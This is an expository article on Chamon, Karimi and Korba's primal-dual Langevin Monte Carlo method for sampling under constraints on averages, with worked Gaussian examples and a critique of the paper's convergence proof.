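# Chamon, Karimi and Korba on constrained sampling with primal-dual Langevin Monte Carlo

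## The problem of sampling under requirements, and why Chamon's group took it up

In *Constrained Sampling with Primal-Dual Langevin Monte Carlo* (NeurIPS 2024), Chamon, Karimi and Korba introduced primal-dual Langevin Monte Carlo (PD-LMC), a method for drawing random samples from a probability distribution while keeping chosen averages within stated limits. The paper combines sampling, an old problem in computational statistics, with constrained learning, which trains models to meet explicit requirements such as fairness or safety. Luiz Chamon has worked on constrained learning since about 2020.

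### Why one samples at all

Ordinary training returns one model. For example, a logistic regression can predict from socioeconomic records whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, a task the 2024 paper uses as a test case. The model has a list of weights, roughly one per feature, and training picks the list that fits the data best. But many other lists usually fit almost as well and give different predictions for some people.

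A Bayesian statistician keeps all the possible lists of weights for a model and assigns probabilities to them. The prior is a distribution over weights that expresses what seems plausible before any data come in. Multiplying the prior by the probability that each list of weights assigns to the data, then rescaling, gives the posterior, in which better-supported weights are more probable. Each draw from the posterior is a plausible model. Averaging the predictions of many such models gives a single prediction, and the spread of their predictions measures how much uncertainty remains after seeing the data.

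The trouble is the rescaling. One can write the density of the target distribution $\pi$ as

$$\pi(x) = \frac{e^{-f(x)}}{Z},$$

where $x$ is the thing to sample (here, the weights) and the potential $f$ is low where $x$ is plausible. For the income model with a standard Gaussian prior, $f$ is just the usual training loss plus half the squared length of the weight vector, so anyone can evaluate it. The constant $Z$ is the integral of $e^{-f}$ over every possible $x$, and beyond a handful of dimensions that integral is usually out of reach. A practical sampler has to work from $f$ alone.

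### Langevin Monte Carlo as gradient descent

Langevin Monte Carlo (LMC) does so with a very short rule. From the current point $x_k$ it takes a small gradient step towards likelier points and adds Gaussian noise $\beta_k$:

$$x_{k+1} = x_k - \gamma \nabla f(x_k) + \sqrt{2\gamma}\,\beta_k .$$

The step size is $\gamma$. Since $Z$ does not depend on $x$, it drops out of the gradient.

Explaining why this works requires two measures of how far apart two distributions are. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of $\mu$ from $\pi$ is the average of $\log(\mu/\pi)$ over draws from $\mu$, and it is zero only when the two are equal. The Wasserstein distance is the square root of the least average squared distance that mass must travel to turn one distribution into the other. For two bell curves of equal width $s$ with centres a distance $a$ apart, the Wasserstein distance is $a$ whatever the width,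 while the KL divergence is $a^2/(2s^2)$, which grows without bound as the curves narrow and stop overlapping.

With the density above, the KL divergence splits into parts:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\mu\|\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\mu[f] + \int \mu\log\mu \,dx+ \log Z .$$

(The paper prints the constant with a minus sign, but this error has no consequences.) The gradient step in LMC moves all the mass downhill, which lowers the average of $f$. The noise spreads the mass out, which lowers the middle term, the negative entropy. Without the noise, all the mass would end up at a minimum of $f$, giving a single best model again.

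In 1998, Jordan, Kinderlehrer and Otto showed that the distribution of the Langevin diffusion, the continuous-time process behind LMC, follows the path of steepest descent of the KL divergence when distance is measured with the Wasserstein distance. *Strictly Constrained Generative Modeling via Split Augmented Langevin Sampling* (2025) accordingly treats the LMC chain as a particle approximation of gradient descent in the space of distributions. The approximation has a small bias. For instance, on a standard Gaussian with a step size of 0.1, the chain settles at a variance of about 1.05 instead of 1.

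### The problem with requirements added

Chamon and his co-authors do not want samples from $\pi$ itself. They want samples from the distribution closest to $\pi$ that meets a list of requirements:

$$\min_{\mu}\ \mathrm{KL}(\mu\|\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\mu}[g_i(x)]\le 0\ (i=1,\dots,I),\quad \mathbb{E}_{\mu}[h_j(x)]=0\ (j=1,\dots,J).$$

The minimum is over all distributions on $\mathbb{R}^d$ with finite second moments, and the solution is the constrained distribution $\mu^\star$. Limits other than zero fit the same form. For example, to keep the average of some quantity below 5, one sets $g$ to that quantity minus 5.

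A requirement in this sense is a condition on the average over samples, not on each sample. Let the target be a standard bell curve centred on 0. If every sample must be at least 1, the answer is the part of the curve to the right of 1. If only the average must be at least 1, the answer is the whole curve shifted to centre on 1, and half of the samples still fall below 1. Similarly, in a fair posterior with a limit on the average over models, any one model drawn from it can violate the limit.

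Chamon and colleagues propose three uses. The first is sampling from a convex set, by requiring that the average amount by which samples fall outside it is zero. The second is sampling a Bayesian model whose average rate of positive predictions within a protected group is close to the rate in the whole population or above it. The third is asking counterfactual questions, such as what a model of the stock market would look like if average returns had been higher. The minimum KL divergence then measures how implausible that assumption is.

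### Why methods for support constraints do not carry over

Most of the literature on constrained sampling still concerns support constraints, which every sample must meet. For example, *Penalized Nonreversible Langevin for Constrained Sampling* (2026) defines the problem as sampling from a density proportional to $e^{-f}$ inside a region and zero outside it. The standard methods all use the region. Projected LMC, which *Accelerating Constrained Sampling* (2025) traces to Bubeck and colleagues in 2015, takes an ordinary Langevin step and moves any point that has left the region back into it. Barrier methods add a term that keeps the sampler away from the region's edge. Mirror methods run the sampler in transformed coordinates that suit the region's shape. Each method needs an explicit formula for its projection, barrier or mirror map. A requirement on an average doesn't define a region of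 allowed points, so there is no such formula to write.

Rejection sampling draws samples without regard to the constraint and discards those that violate it. Chamon and colleagues grant that it can handle constraints of any nature, but object that it wastes more samples as the dimension and the intricacy of the constraint grow. Requirements seem to pose a more basic difficulty, because no individual sample violates them. One would instead have to discard samples at rates that turn $\pi$ into $\mu^\star$, and finding those rates would already mean solving most of the problem.

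Fixed penalties come closest, because adding a multiple of the violation to $f$ changes the distribution as a whole. But the multiple that brings the average exactly to its limit differs from problem to problem, and one picked in advance doesn't guarantee that the limit will be met. The paper classifies existing methods in a grid by whether they constrain samples or distributions and whether the constraints are soft or hard. PD-LMC is the only method listed under hard constraints on distributions. This slightly overstates its novelty, since Liu, Tong and Liu had tackled the same kind of requirement in 2021, as the text of the paper acknowledges. Their algorithm, however, needs exact averages over distributions that nobody can integrate.

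### Constrained learning before 2024

Chamon came to the problem from the training of single models, where he had met the same objection to penalties. His slides *learning under requirements* (2024) put it in terms of image classifiers that must withstand tampering with their inputs: no simple relation links the penalty weight to the robustness that results, the right weight changes with the dataset and the model, and nothing ensures that a requirement met on the training data holds on new data. His alternative is to write the requirement as a constraint. One minimises an average loss over models $f_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, subject to

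$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathfrak{D}_i}\big[\ell_i(f_\theta(x),y)\big]\le c_i ,$$

where each $\mathfrak{D}_i$ is a data distribution (say, the records of one subgroup) and each $\ell_i$ a measure of what must stay small there.

In an early conference paper, *The empirical duality gap of constrained statistical learning*, Chamon, Paternain and colleagues (2020) used duality to address this problem, and the two papers that followed built the theory. Duality replaces each hard limit with a penalty for exceeding it, weighted by a multiplier. One finds the best model for given multipliers, then chooses the multipliers to make the resulting value as high as possible. That value never exceeds the value of the original problem. Any shortfall is the duality gap, and where there is a gap, solving the penalized problem may not solve the original one.

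Chamon and Ribeiro (2020), in *Probably Approximately Correct Constrained Learning*, began with a definition. In classical learning theory a class of models is probably approximately correct (PAC) learnable if, given enough data, some procedure returns with high probability a model whose true loss is within $\epsilon$ of the best. Their constrained version, PACC, demands in addition that the model meet every requirement on average to within $\epsilon$. The definition has lasted: *Everywhere Learning* (2026) still builds on it. They then bounded what duality costs. For losses that are convex in the model's prediction, the dual problem gives a solution whose loss exceeds the optimum by at most

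$$\epsilon_0 = (1 + \text{total size of the multipliers})\cdot M\nu ,$$

plus an error that vanishes with more data. Here $M$ is the steepness of the losses and $\nu$ measures how poorly the chosen parametrisation, a neural network for example, covers the richer convex class of functions behind it. Large multipliers mean that the limits bite hard, so a demanding requirement magnifies the shortcomings of a poor network.

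The algorithm that goes with the theorem trains a model at fixed multipliers, raises the multiplier of each violated requirement, lowers the others (never below zero) and trains again. Chamon and Ribeiro tried it on the income data. When they reversed the recorded gender in the test records, an unconstrained network changed its prediction for about 8% of them, and the constrained network did so for less than 1%.

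In *Constrained Learning with Non-Convex Losses*, Chamon, Paternain and colleagues (2021) published a counterexample to a theorem in the 2020 paper. The theorem stated that any PAC learnable class is also PACC learnable by minimising the training loss subject to the limits measured on the training data. The counterexample has only two candidate models. The better one meets two requirements with no margin, so the slightest sampling error makes it appear to break one of them. With probability one, the procedure then picks the worse model, which has twice the loss, however much data it gets. Chamon states in later slides that PAC learnability does not imply PACC learnability.

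The same paper, published in a journal in 2023, extended the duality result to non-convex losses, which matter because rates of positive predictions are non-convex. The duality gap is still zero if one optimises over a rich enough class of functions instead of over network parameters. For classification, this requires that no single input has positive probability and that the class contains every function that matches one member on part of the input space and another member elsewhere. Intuitively, dividing the inputs finely between two models imitates an average of the two. A real network still has a gap proportional to $M\nu$ plus the sampling error, magnified as before by the multipliers.

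### From one model to a distribution over models

When the unknown is a distribution, the averaging that had to be arranged carefully in 2021 is automatic. Drawing from $\mu_0$ with probability $t$ and from $\mu_1$ otherwise gives another distribution, and its average of $g$ is the same blend of the two separate averages, even if $g$ is not convex. The KL divergence is also convex along such mixtures. The sampling problem is therefore convex for any $f$, $g$ and $h$, and the duality gap is exactly zero provided some distribution at finite KL divergence from $\pi$ meets the equalities and strictly satisfies the inequalities. Since the unknown is not restricted to what a network can represent, $\nu$ disappears.

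Requirements are harder to handle in sampling than in training. In training, the requirement is an average over a fixed set of data, which one can compute for any model by running through the records. In sampling, it is an average over $\mu$, which is known only through the samples, and every change of the multipliers changes the sampler's target distribution. *Constrained Diffusion Models with Primal-Dual Inference* (2026) describes PD-LMC as searching for the multipliers at sampling time and estimating the averages from its own chain. Earlier constrained diffusion models search for the multipliers during training, after which the sampler stays fixed.

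Langevin steps move mass through space, along Wasserstein paths, so convexity along mixtures does not determine how they behave. For convexity along Wasserstein paths, Chamon, Karimi and Korba require $f$ and $g$ to be convex and $h$ to be linear. This part of the work relies on viewing sampling as optimisation over measures, a subject Anna Korba, of CREST and ENSAE in Paris, had already worked on. The convergence analysis uses methods similar to those in *The Wasserstein proximal gradient algorithm*, which Korba wrote with Salim and Luise in 2020. The remaining author, Mohammad Reza Karimi, was at ETH Zürich.

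Chamon received his doctorate from the University of Pennsylvania in 2020 and led a research group in Stuttgart when the paper came out. He now co-directs a master's programme in trustworthy AI, according to École Polytechnique's *Meet Sonia Vanier and Luiz Chamon, Specialization Directors*. In the abstract of *The 5 W's and H of constrained learning*, his keynote at a NeurIPS workshop in December 2025, he lists sampling among the uses of constrained learning, alongside machine learning for science and safe reinforcement learning, and argues for "engineered intelligence that explicitly does what we want". He gave the talk again in February 2026 at Université Paris-Saclay's *« Le Séminaire Palaisien »*.

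Chamon and colleagues claim much less in the checklist that NeurIPS attaches to each paper. They state that the work has no direct social impact, positive or negative, and describe the experiments as illustrative, taking a few minutes on a standard laptop. That is a fair description of a general-purpose sampler, but a little odd for a paper that offers fairness as a main use. Chamon and Ribeiro had said more about the risks in 2020, warning that models trained under constraints are not necessarily safe or fair and that the choice of constraints can itself be a source of bias.

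## How duality solves the problem and yields an algorithm

The constrained distribution $\mu^\star$ can have any shape, but one number per requirement, called a multiplier, is enough to determine it. The duality argument gives the form of $\mu^\star$ in terms of these multipliers, and the algorithm finds them while it samples.

### The tilted density

Attach a multiplier $\lambda_i\ge 0$ to each inequality and a multiplier $\nu_j$ of either sign to each equality. Adding the weighted requirements to the objective gives the Lagrangian:

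$$L(\mu,\lambda,\nu)=\mathrm{KL}(\mu\|\pi)+\sum_{i=1}^{I}\lambda_i\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[g_i]+\sum_{j=1}^{J}\nu_j\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[h_j].$$

The KL divergence already contains an average over $\mu$, that of $f$, and the new terms are averages over $\mu$ too. They merge into a single potential $U=f+\lambda^\top g+\nu^\top h$, where $\lambda^\top g$ is short for the sum of all the $\lambda_i g_i$, and likewise for $h$. Writing $\mu_{\lambda\nu}=e^{-U}/Z_{\lambda\nu}$ for the density that belongs to this potential, one gets

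$$L(\mu,\lambda,\nu)=\mathrm{KL}(\mu\|\mu_{\lambda\nu})+\log\frac{Z}{Z_{\lambda\nu}}.$$

Only the first term depends on $\mu$, and it is zero when $\mu=\mu_{\lambda\nu}$. So for fixed multipliers the best distribution is $\mu_{\lambda\nu}$, which is the target $\pi$ multiplied by $e^{-\lambda^\top g-\nu^\top h}$ and rescaled. Ordinary Langevin Monte Carlo can sample from it by using $U$ in place of $f$.

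What remains is the dual function,

$$d(\lambda,\nu)=\log\frac{Z}{Z_{\lambda\nu}}=-\log\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[e^{-\lambda^\top g-\nu^\top h}\big].$$

For any distribution that meets the requirements, the added terms in the Lagrangian are zero or negative, so $d$ never exceeds the optimal KL divergence $P^\star$. The dual problem is to find the multipliers that give the highest such lower bound, $D^\star$.

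This problem is concave whatever $f$, $g$ and $h$ are. For each fixed $\mu$, the Lagrangian is an affine function of the multipliers, and $d$ is the pointwise minimum of these functions, which is always concave. *Constrained Diffusion Models with Primal-Dual Inference* also shows this using the derivatives of $d$. Its slope is the average of the constraint functions under the current tilt, and its curvature is minus their covariance, which can't be positive.

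### Proposition 2.2 and a worked example

Suppose some distribution at finite KL divergence from $\pi$ meets the equalities and satisfies every inequality with room to spare. This is Slater's condition. Under it, Chamon and colleagues state in their Proposition 2.2 that $P^\star=D^\star$, that finite multipliers $(\lambda^\star,\nu^\star)$ attain the maximum, and that the constrained distribution is the matching tilt:

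$$\mu^\star=\mu_{\lambda^\star\nu^\star}\propto \pi\,e^{-\lambda^{\star\top}g-\nu^{\star\top}h}.$$

The solution $\mu^\star$ and the optimal multipliers also form a saddle point of the Lagrangian, meaning that $\mu^\star$ minimizes it when the multipliers are held at their optimal values, and those multipliers maximize it when the distribution is held at $\mu^\star$.

The multipliers also measure what each requirement costs. Let $P^\star(u,v)$ be the optimal KL divergence when the limits move from zero to $\mathbb{E}_\mu[g_i]\le u_i$ and $\mathbb{E}_\mu[h_j]=v_j$. Then

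$$P^\star(u,v)\ \ge\ P^\star-\lambda^{\star\top}u-\nu^{\star\top}v,$$

and where $P^\star(u,v)$ is differentiable at zero, its slopes there are exactly $-\lambda^\star$ and $-\nu^\star$. A requirement with a multiplier of zero costs nothing, and dropping it leaves the solution unchanged.

A Gaussian example shows all of this at once. Let $\pi$ be the standard bell curve $\mathcal{N}(0,1)$ and require a mean of 1, so that $h(x)=1-x$. The tilted potential is

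$$U(x)=\tfrac{x^2}{2}+\nu(1-x)=\tfrac{(x-\nu)^2}{2}+\nu-\tfrac{\nu^2}{2}.$$

The tilt is therefore $\mathcal{N}(\nu,1)$, the same curve centered at $\nu$, and the dual function is $d(\nu)=\nu-\nu^2/2$. Its maximum is 0.5, at $\nu^\star=1$. The solution is $\mathcal{N}(1,1)$, and its KL divergence from the target is also 0.5. Loosening the requirement by $v$, so that the mean need only be $1-v$, changes the optimal divergence to $(1-v)^2/2$. Its slope at $v=0$ is $-1$, which equals $-\nu^\star$. For $v=0.1$, the linear estimate based on this slope is 0.4, and the true value is 0.405.

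The proof consists mostly of references to textbooks, and it assumes that a closest distribution exists. Some requirements have no closest distribution. One example is requiring $\mathbb{E}_\mu[x^3]=1$ with the same bell curve. Moving about one part in a thousand of the mass to a bell curve centred on 10 meets this requirement at a KL divergence of less than 0.05, and moving one part in a million to a curve centred on 100 meets it at about 0.005. The divergence can get as close to zero as one likes but never reaches it, so no distribution is closest. Bounded constraint functions, such as rates of positive predictions, do not have this problem.

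The tilt is much older than the paper. Smith, Diamant and Trippe (2025), in *Calibrating Generative Models to Distributional Constraints*, trace it to work on maximum entropy from the 1950s and use it to correct trained generators, such as protein models that produce certain structures more often than they occur in nature. They can draw samples from the untilted model, so they use those samples to estimate the multipliers and fine-tune the model towards the tilted distribution. In their simulations, this estimate failed beyond 30 requirements, while penalizing violations worked with up to a thousand. Lempereur, Cuvelle–Magar and colleagues (2026), in *MGD*, start from the same exponential form for turbulent flows and stock prices, but avoid Langevin sampling because they would have to repeat it for each new value of the multipliers. *Constrained Diffusers for Safe Planning and Control* (2025)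 keeps the Langevin steps and alternates them with multiplier updates.

### Slater's condition and strict constraints

The room to spare in Slater's condition is what keeps the multipliers finite. Say a distribution at KL divergence $C$ satisfies every inequality by at least $\delta$. Putting it into the Lagrangian gives $D^\star\le C-\delta\sum_i\lambda_i^\star$, and so

$$\sum_i\lambda_i^\star\le\frac{C-D^\star}{\delta}.$$

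The bound grows without limit as the slack in the constraints shrinks to zero. The condition requires some distribution to satisfy the constraints on average with slack, which is possible even when no single point satisfies them. In a wireless network, for instance, interference may prevent any one setting of the transmitters from giving all users their minimum rate, while alternating between settings gives them that rate on average.

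To impose a support constraint, which keeps samples in the region where $s(x)\le 0$, Chamon and colleagues set $g(x)=\max(0,s(x))$ and require $\mathbb{E}_\mu[g]\le 0$. Slater's condition fails for this constraint because $g$ is never negative, so its average can't be strictly below zero.

A standard bell curve whose samples must all be at least 1 shows the effect. Here $g(x)=\max(0,1-x)$, and the tilt leaves the density above 1 alone but multiplies the density below 1 by $e^{-\lambda(1-x)}$, which is never zero. About 14% of the mass is still below 1 with a multiplier of 10, and about 1.5% with a multiplier of 100. *Strictly Constrained Generative Modeling via Split Augmented Langevin Sampling* proves in general that no finite multiplier attains the optimum and no finite penalty can confine the samples to the region.

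Rewriting the constraint as an equality, $\mathbb{E}_\mu[\max(0,1-x)]=0$, doesn't help, and it exposes a gap in Proposition 2.2. The bell curve cut off at 1 meets this equality and has a finite KL divergence, so the condition as Chamon and colleagues print it holds, but there is still no finite multiplier. The theorem that Smith and colleagues use has a better condition, which is that the required value must lie strictly inside the range of averages that distributions can reach. Here the average can take any value above zero but none below, so zero is on the edge of the range and the condition fails. In the Gaussian example the mean can fall on either side of 1, so the condition holds.

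Chamon and colleagues avoid the problem by allowing a small slack. In their truncated-Gaussian experiments, the limit on the average is 0.005 in one dimension and 0.001 in two, so any distribution inside the region meets the constraint with that much room to spare. The theory then applies again, but the slack limits only how far samples stray on average, so some can still fall outside the region. For the bell curve that must stay above 1, a slack of 0.005 leads to a multiplier of about 18 and leaves roughly 8% of the mass below 1.

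For physical simulations that must conserve mass or energy, this is not good enough. The Split Augmented Langevin method therefore gives each point $x$ a partner $z$ that always stays in the allowed set $\mathcal{C}$. The point $x$ takes Langevin steps with a pull towards $z$. The partner moves towards $x$, and a projection then returns it to the set. The multiplier acts on the average gap between them, through the requirement $\mathbb{E}[x-z]=0$, and a penalty $\tfrac{\rho}{2}\mathbb{E}\|x-z\|^2$ keeps them close. The gap can err in either direction, so finite multipliers exist again. (The published proof uses an example in which $z$ leaves the set, but one can repair it by fixing $z$ anywhere in the set and centring $x$ on it.)

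The method outputs $z$, so every sample is valid. However, the distribution of $z$ matches the desired one exactly only as $\rho$ goes to infinity, and the method needs a projection onto $\mathcal{C}$. It handles support constraints but cannot replace PD-LMC for requirements on averages.

### From dual ascent to PD-LMC

Because the dual function is concave and its slope is the average constraint value, the obvious way to find the multipliers is to climb:

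$$\lambda_{k+1}=\big[\lambda_k+\eta_k\,\mathbb{E}_{\mu_{\lambda_k\nu_k}}[g]\big]_+,\qquad \nu_{k+1}=\nu_k+\eta_k\,\mathbb{E}_{\mu_{\lambda_k\nu_k}}[h].$$

Here $\eta_k$ is the step size, and $[\cdot]_+$ replaces negative values with zero. This is dual ascent, which Chamon and Ribeiro had used to train single models. Dual ascent is hard to apply to sampling because each update requires an exact average over the current tilt, which is as hard to integrate as the target.

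In 2021, Liu, Tong and Liu posed the same KL problem with a single inequality constraint in *Sampling with Trustworthy Constraints*, for much the same reasons. Their fairness requirement limits the squared covariance between a person's gender and the model's prediction. Another example requires a loan model to follow explicit rules, such as refusing applicants with the lowest credit rank and no job. They ran $n$ Langevin chains in parallel with a shared multiplier, which they updated using the average of $g$ over the chains' current positions. With this update, the chains no longer have to converge to each tilted distribution before the multiplier changes.

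Liu and colleagues found that the results could depend on the multiplier's starting value and step size, and in their experiments they tried seven step sizes between 0.001 and 1,000. They also proposed computing the multiplier from scratch at each step so that the average violation decays at a set exponential rate. They proved that both methods converge in continuous time with infinitely many chains, and left discrete steps and finitely many chains to future work.

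Chamon and colleagues correctly object that the proofs ignore the error from using a finite number of chains. For one constraint function with finite variance, the error of an average over $n$ independent samples shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$ in any dimension, so their further claim that an accurate average may take a number of samples exponential in the dimension is misleading. That many samples are needed to approximate a whole distribution.

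Their own answer is to drop the average. PD-LMC, their Algorithm 1, starts from a random $x_0$ and multipliers of zero, and repeats three lines:

$$\begin{aligned}
x_{k+1}&=x_k-\eta_k\nabla_xU(x_k,\lambda_k,\nu_k)+\sqrt{2\eta_k}\,\beta_k,\\
\lambda_{k+1}&=\big[\lambda_k+\eta_k\,g(x_k)\big]_+,\\
\nu_{k+1}&=\nu_k+\eta_k\,h(x_k).
\end{aligned}$$

The first line is an ordinary Langevin step on the current tilt, with gradient $\nabla f+\lambda_k^\top\nabla g+\nu_k^\top\nabla h$. The second raises the multiplier of each inequality that the current sample violates and lowers the others, with a floor at zero. The third updates the equality multipliers without a floor, because an average can be above or below the value an equality requires. The chain goes down the Lagrangian in $x$ while the multipliers go up it, to look for a saddle point.

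A single sample is a poor estimate of an average, but the errors largely cancel over many steps. With a constant step size $\eta$, the third line gives $\nu_K=\eta\sum_k h(x_k)$ after $K$ steps, so the average of $h$ over the whole run is exactly $\nu_K/(\eta K)$. This average goes to zero as long as $\nu_K$ grows more slowly than $K$. The same argument bounds the average of $g$ from above. The convergence theorems cover how fast the samples approach $\mu^\star$.

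Unlike the duality result, the first line requires gradients of $g$ and $h$. Kinks, as in $\max(0,s(x))$, are harmless, but a count of yes-or-no decisions doesn't work because its gradient is zero almost everywhere, so it gives the chain no direction to move in. The paper's fairness requirement therefore uses predicted probabilities instead of final decisions.

In the Gaussian example one can follow the expected values by hand. With a step of 0.1, the updates for the mean $m$ of the sample and the mean multiplier $\nu$ are

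$$m_{k+1}=0.9\,m_k+0.1\,\nu_k,\qquad \nu_{k+1}=\nu_k+0.1\,(1-m_k).$$

Starting from $(0,0)$, the mean and multiplier $(m,\nu)$ go to $(0,\,0.1)$, then $(0.01,\,0.2)$, then $(0.029,\,0.299)$. The multiplier rises first, which then raises the mean. The mean reaches 1 around step 23, but the multiplier is about 1.34 by then, so the mean overshoots to about 1.2 near step 35. Both then spiral in towards 1.

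In a single run, the multiplier responds to one noisy sample at a time, and in this example it keeps swinging around 1 with a standard deviation of about 1. Reducing the step size shared by the sample and the multiplier slows the swings but doesn't shrink them. As that step size shrinks, the samples still approach the right distribution here, though not for every target. Averaging over 100 chains, as Liu and colleagues might, would cut the swings to about 0.1 but take 100 times as much computation per step. Making the multiplier's step 100 times smaller than the sample's would reduce them as much, but the multiplier would then take far longer to reach 1.

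## What the convergence theorems prove and where they stop

Chamon and colleagues give two convergence theorems. Theorem 3.3 covers PD-LMC when the target and the requirements are convex, and Theorem 3.6 covers dual LMC, a slower variant, when they are not convex. The proof of Theorem 3.3 works if the algorithm updates the multipliers using exact averages. But PD-LMC updates them from one sample at a time. The proof contains an error in that case, and on some targets the algorithm converges to a distribution other than $\mu^\star$.

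### The bounds in the convex case

Besides Slater's condition, Theorem 3.3 assumes that $f$ and the $g_i$ are convex and the $h_j$ linear, so that the tilted potential $U$ is convex for any multipliers. It also assumes that the gradients of $f$, $g$ and $h$, and the values of $g$ and $h$, have mean squares below some constant $G^2$ at every iteration. These bounds only have to hold along the run, because requiring them over the whole space would rule out even a Gaussian target, for which the gradient of $f$ grows without limit.

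Of the paper's three applications, only sampling from a convex set meets these conditions. The fairness requirement compares averages of logistic curves, which are not convex. In the stock-market application, the requirements are linear, but the potential is non-convex because it contains the log-determinant of a covariance matrix.

With a constant step size $\eta$, the theorem states that

$$\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big[\mathrm{KL}(\mu_k\|\mu^\star)+\frac m2 W_2^2(\mu_k,\mu^\star)\Big]\le \frac{R_0^2}{\eta K}+\eta G^2\,(3+S).$$

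Here $\mu_k$ is the distribution of $x_k$ over all possible runs, $W_2$ is the Wasserstein distance, and $m \ge 0$ is a lower bound on the curvature of the potential. $S$ is the average of $\mathbb E\|\lambda_k\|^2+\mathbb E\|\nu_k\|^2$ over the $K$ iterations. The constant $R_0^2$ measures how far the start is from the solution. It is the sum of the squared Wasserstein distance from the starting distribution to $\mu^\star$, the squared size of the best multipliers, and a small term for the first step. More iterations shrink the first term on the right, but the second remains and is proportional to $\eta$.

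Steps that shrink like $R_0/(G\sqrt k)$ remove this floor. If each iteration counts in proportion to its step size, the average on the left is then at most

$$\frac{R_0G\,(1+\log K)}{\sqrt K}\Big(3+\max_k\big\{\mathbb E\|\lambda_k\|^2+\mathbb E\|\nu_k\|^2\big\}\Big).$$

Proposition 3.4 turns a bound on the divergences into a bound on the error in averages, which are what most users want from a sampler. If the weighted average of the divergences is at most $\Delta_K$, then for any function $\varphi$ with values between $-1$ and 1, the expected average of $\varphi$ over the run is within $\sqrt{2\Delta_K}$ of its average under $\mu^\star$. For a function that changes no faster than its argument, the error is at most $\sqrt{2\Delta_K/m}$, provided $m>0$.

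The square root makes these guarantees weak. If $R_0=G=1$ and the squared multipliers sum to at most 1, a million steps of shrinking size give a bound of about 0.06 on the average KL divergence. This allows an error of up to 0.34 in an average that must lie between $-1$ and 1. Guaranteeing an error of at most 0.1 takes about 270 million steps. Someone who fixes the number of steps in advance can get better bounds with a constant step size. For a million steps, $\eta=0.0005$ gives a KL bound of 0.004 and an error of up to 0.09.

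Both bounds contain the multipliers that the algorithm produces, so they are useful only if those multipliers stay bounded. Chamon and colleagues point out that one can cap the multipliers at a level high enough to include the optimal ones. They also prove that some sequence of step sizes keeps the multipliers bounded without a cap. But each step size in their proof depends on the current KL divergence from $\mu^\star$, which nobody running the sampler can compute.

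The bounds apply to an average over iterations, so the last sample may come from a worse distribution than most. In the Gaussian example, the mean overshot its required value of 1 by about 0.2 before settling. A user who needs a single sample with a guarantee can pick an iteration at random, since the KL divergence of a mixture is never more than the average of its components' divergences. In ordinary optimisation, last-iterate guarantees for saddle-point problems usually need a more elaborate algorithm. *Constrained Diffusion Models with Primal-Dual Inference* gives a last-iterate guarantee for the multipliers, whose initial error shrinks geometrically to a floor set by the step size and the bias of the constraint estimates. Its method replaces the Langevin chain with a diffusion model and averages the constraint over an ensemble of samples that share a multiplier.

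### How the proof works

The proof tracks a single quantity that combines the error in the distribution with the error in the multipliers:

$$V=W_2^2(\mu,\mu^\star)+\|\lambda-\lambda^\star\|^2+\|\nu-\nu^\star\|^2 .$$

If several sets of multipliers are optimal, $V$ uses the nearest.

Let $\mathcal E(\mu,\lambda,\nu)$ be the average of $U$ under $\mu$, and let $\mathcal H(\mu)$ be the negative entropy. One iteration changes $V$ in three ways. Because $U$ is convex, the gradient step adds at most $2\eta\,[\mathcal E(\mu^\star,\lambda_k,\nu_k)-\mathcal E(\mu_k,\lambda_k,\nu_k)]$ to the squared Wasserstein distance, plus an error of order $\eta^2$. The noise adds at most $2\eta\,[\mathcal H(\mu^\star)-\mathcal H(\mu_k)]$ to the same distance. The multiplier updates add at most $2\eta\,[\mathcal E(\mu_k,\lambda_k,\nu_k)-\mathcal E(\mu_k,\lambda^\star,\nu^\star)]$ to the other two terms combined,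 again plus an error of order $\eta^2$.

When these are added, $\mathcal E(\mu_k,\lambda_k,\nu_k)$ cancels. What remains is $2\eta\,[L(\mu^\star,\lambda_k,\nu_k)-L(\mu_k,\lambda^\star,\nu^\star)]$, and the saddle-point property makes this at most $-2\eta\,\mathrm{KL}(\mu_k\|\mu^\star)$. So $V$ falls at every step by an amount proportional to the current divergence, apart from the $\eta^2$ errors. Since $V$ can't go below zero, the divergences can't add up to much more than its starting value, and dividing by $K$ gives the theorem. (With several requirements the $\eta^2$ error should also grow with their number, because their gradients can all point the same way. The proof drops this factor.)

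### The error in the single-sample proof

The cancellation requires the same distribution $\mu_k$ to evolve by ordinary LMC steps and to supply the average used to update the multipliers. Both conditions hold when the averages are exact, because the multipliers are then not random.

When each multiplier update uses a single sample, the multipliers are random, so Chamon and colleagues work with the distribution of $x_k$ given all the multipliers so far. Contrary to what they state, this conditional distribution does not evolve as in regular LMC, because each multiplier update gives information about the sample it used, and the next sample starts from that one.

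In the Gaussian example, where the mean must be 1, $x_k$ can be computed exactly from the multipliers, because $\nu_{k+1}=\nu_k+\eta(1-x_k)$. Given the multipliers, the next sample therefore comes from a narrow Gaussian with variance $2\eta$ around a known point. For $\eta=0.001$, the KL divergence of this Gaussian from $\mathcal N(1,1)$ is always above 2, but the proof implies that its average gets close to zero. The samples taken over all runs do end up with the right distribution, so the error in this example is only in the proof.

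For a skewed target the conclusion is wrong too. This is not a published finding, so the calculation follows in full. Take one dimension and require a mean of $b$, so that $h(x)=b-x$, and let $w=\nu-\nu^\star$ be the error in the multiplier. As the step size shrinks, PD-LMC approaches the process

$$dx=\big(\nu^\star+w-f'(x)\big)dt+\sqrt2\,dW,\qquad dw=(b-x)\,dt,$$

where $W$ is Brownian motion. Suppose that this process has a stationary law with finite moments, and that $x$ then has distribution $\mu^\star$, as the theorem implies. Under a stationary law, the expected rate of change of any function of $x$ and $w$ is zero.

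If we apply this to a function $\varphi(x)$, all the terms without $w$ cancel, because ordinary Langevin dynamics with the multiplier fixed at $\nu^\star$ leaves $\mu^\star$ unchanged. This leaves $\mathbb E[w\varphi'(x)]=0$. Since this holds for every $\varphi$, the average of $w$ at any given $x$ must be zero.

Next take the function $w(x-b)^2$. Terms in which $w$ multiplies a function of $x$ alone vanish by the previous step, which leaves

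$$\mathbb E\big[w^2(x-b)\big]=\tfrac12\,\mathbb E\big[(x-b)^3\big].$$

Finally, the rate of change of $w^3$ is $-3w^2(x-b)$, so $\mathbb E[w^2(x-b)]=0$. Combined with the earlier equations, this gives $\mathbb E[(x-b)^3]=0$. The samples can therefore have distribution $\mu^\star$ only if the third central moment of $\mu^\star$, which measures skew, is zero.

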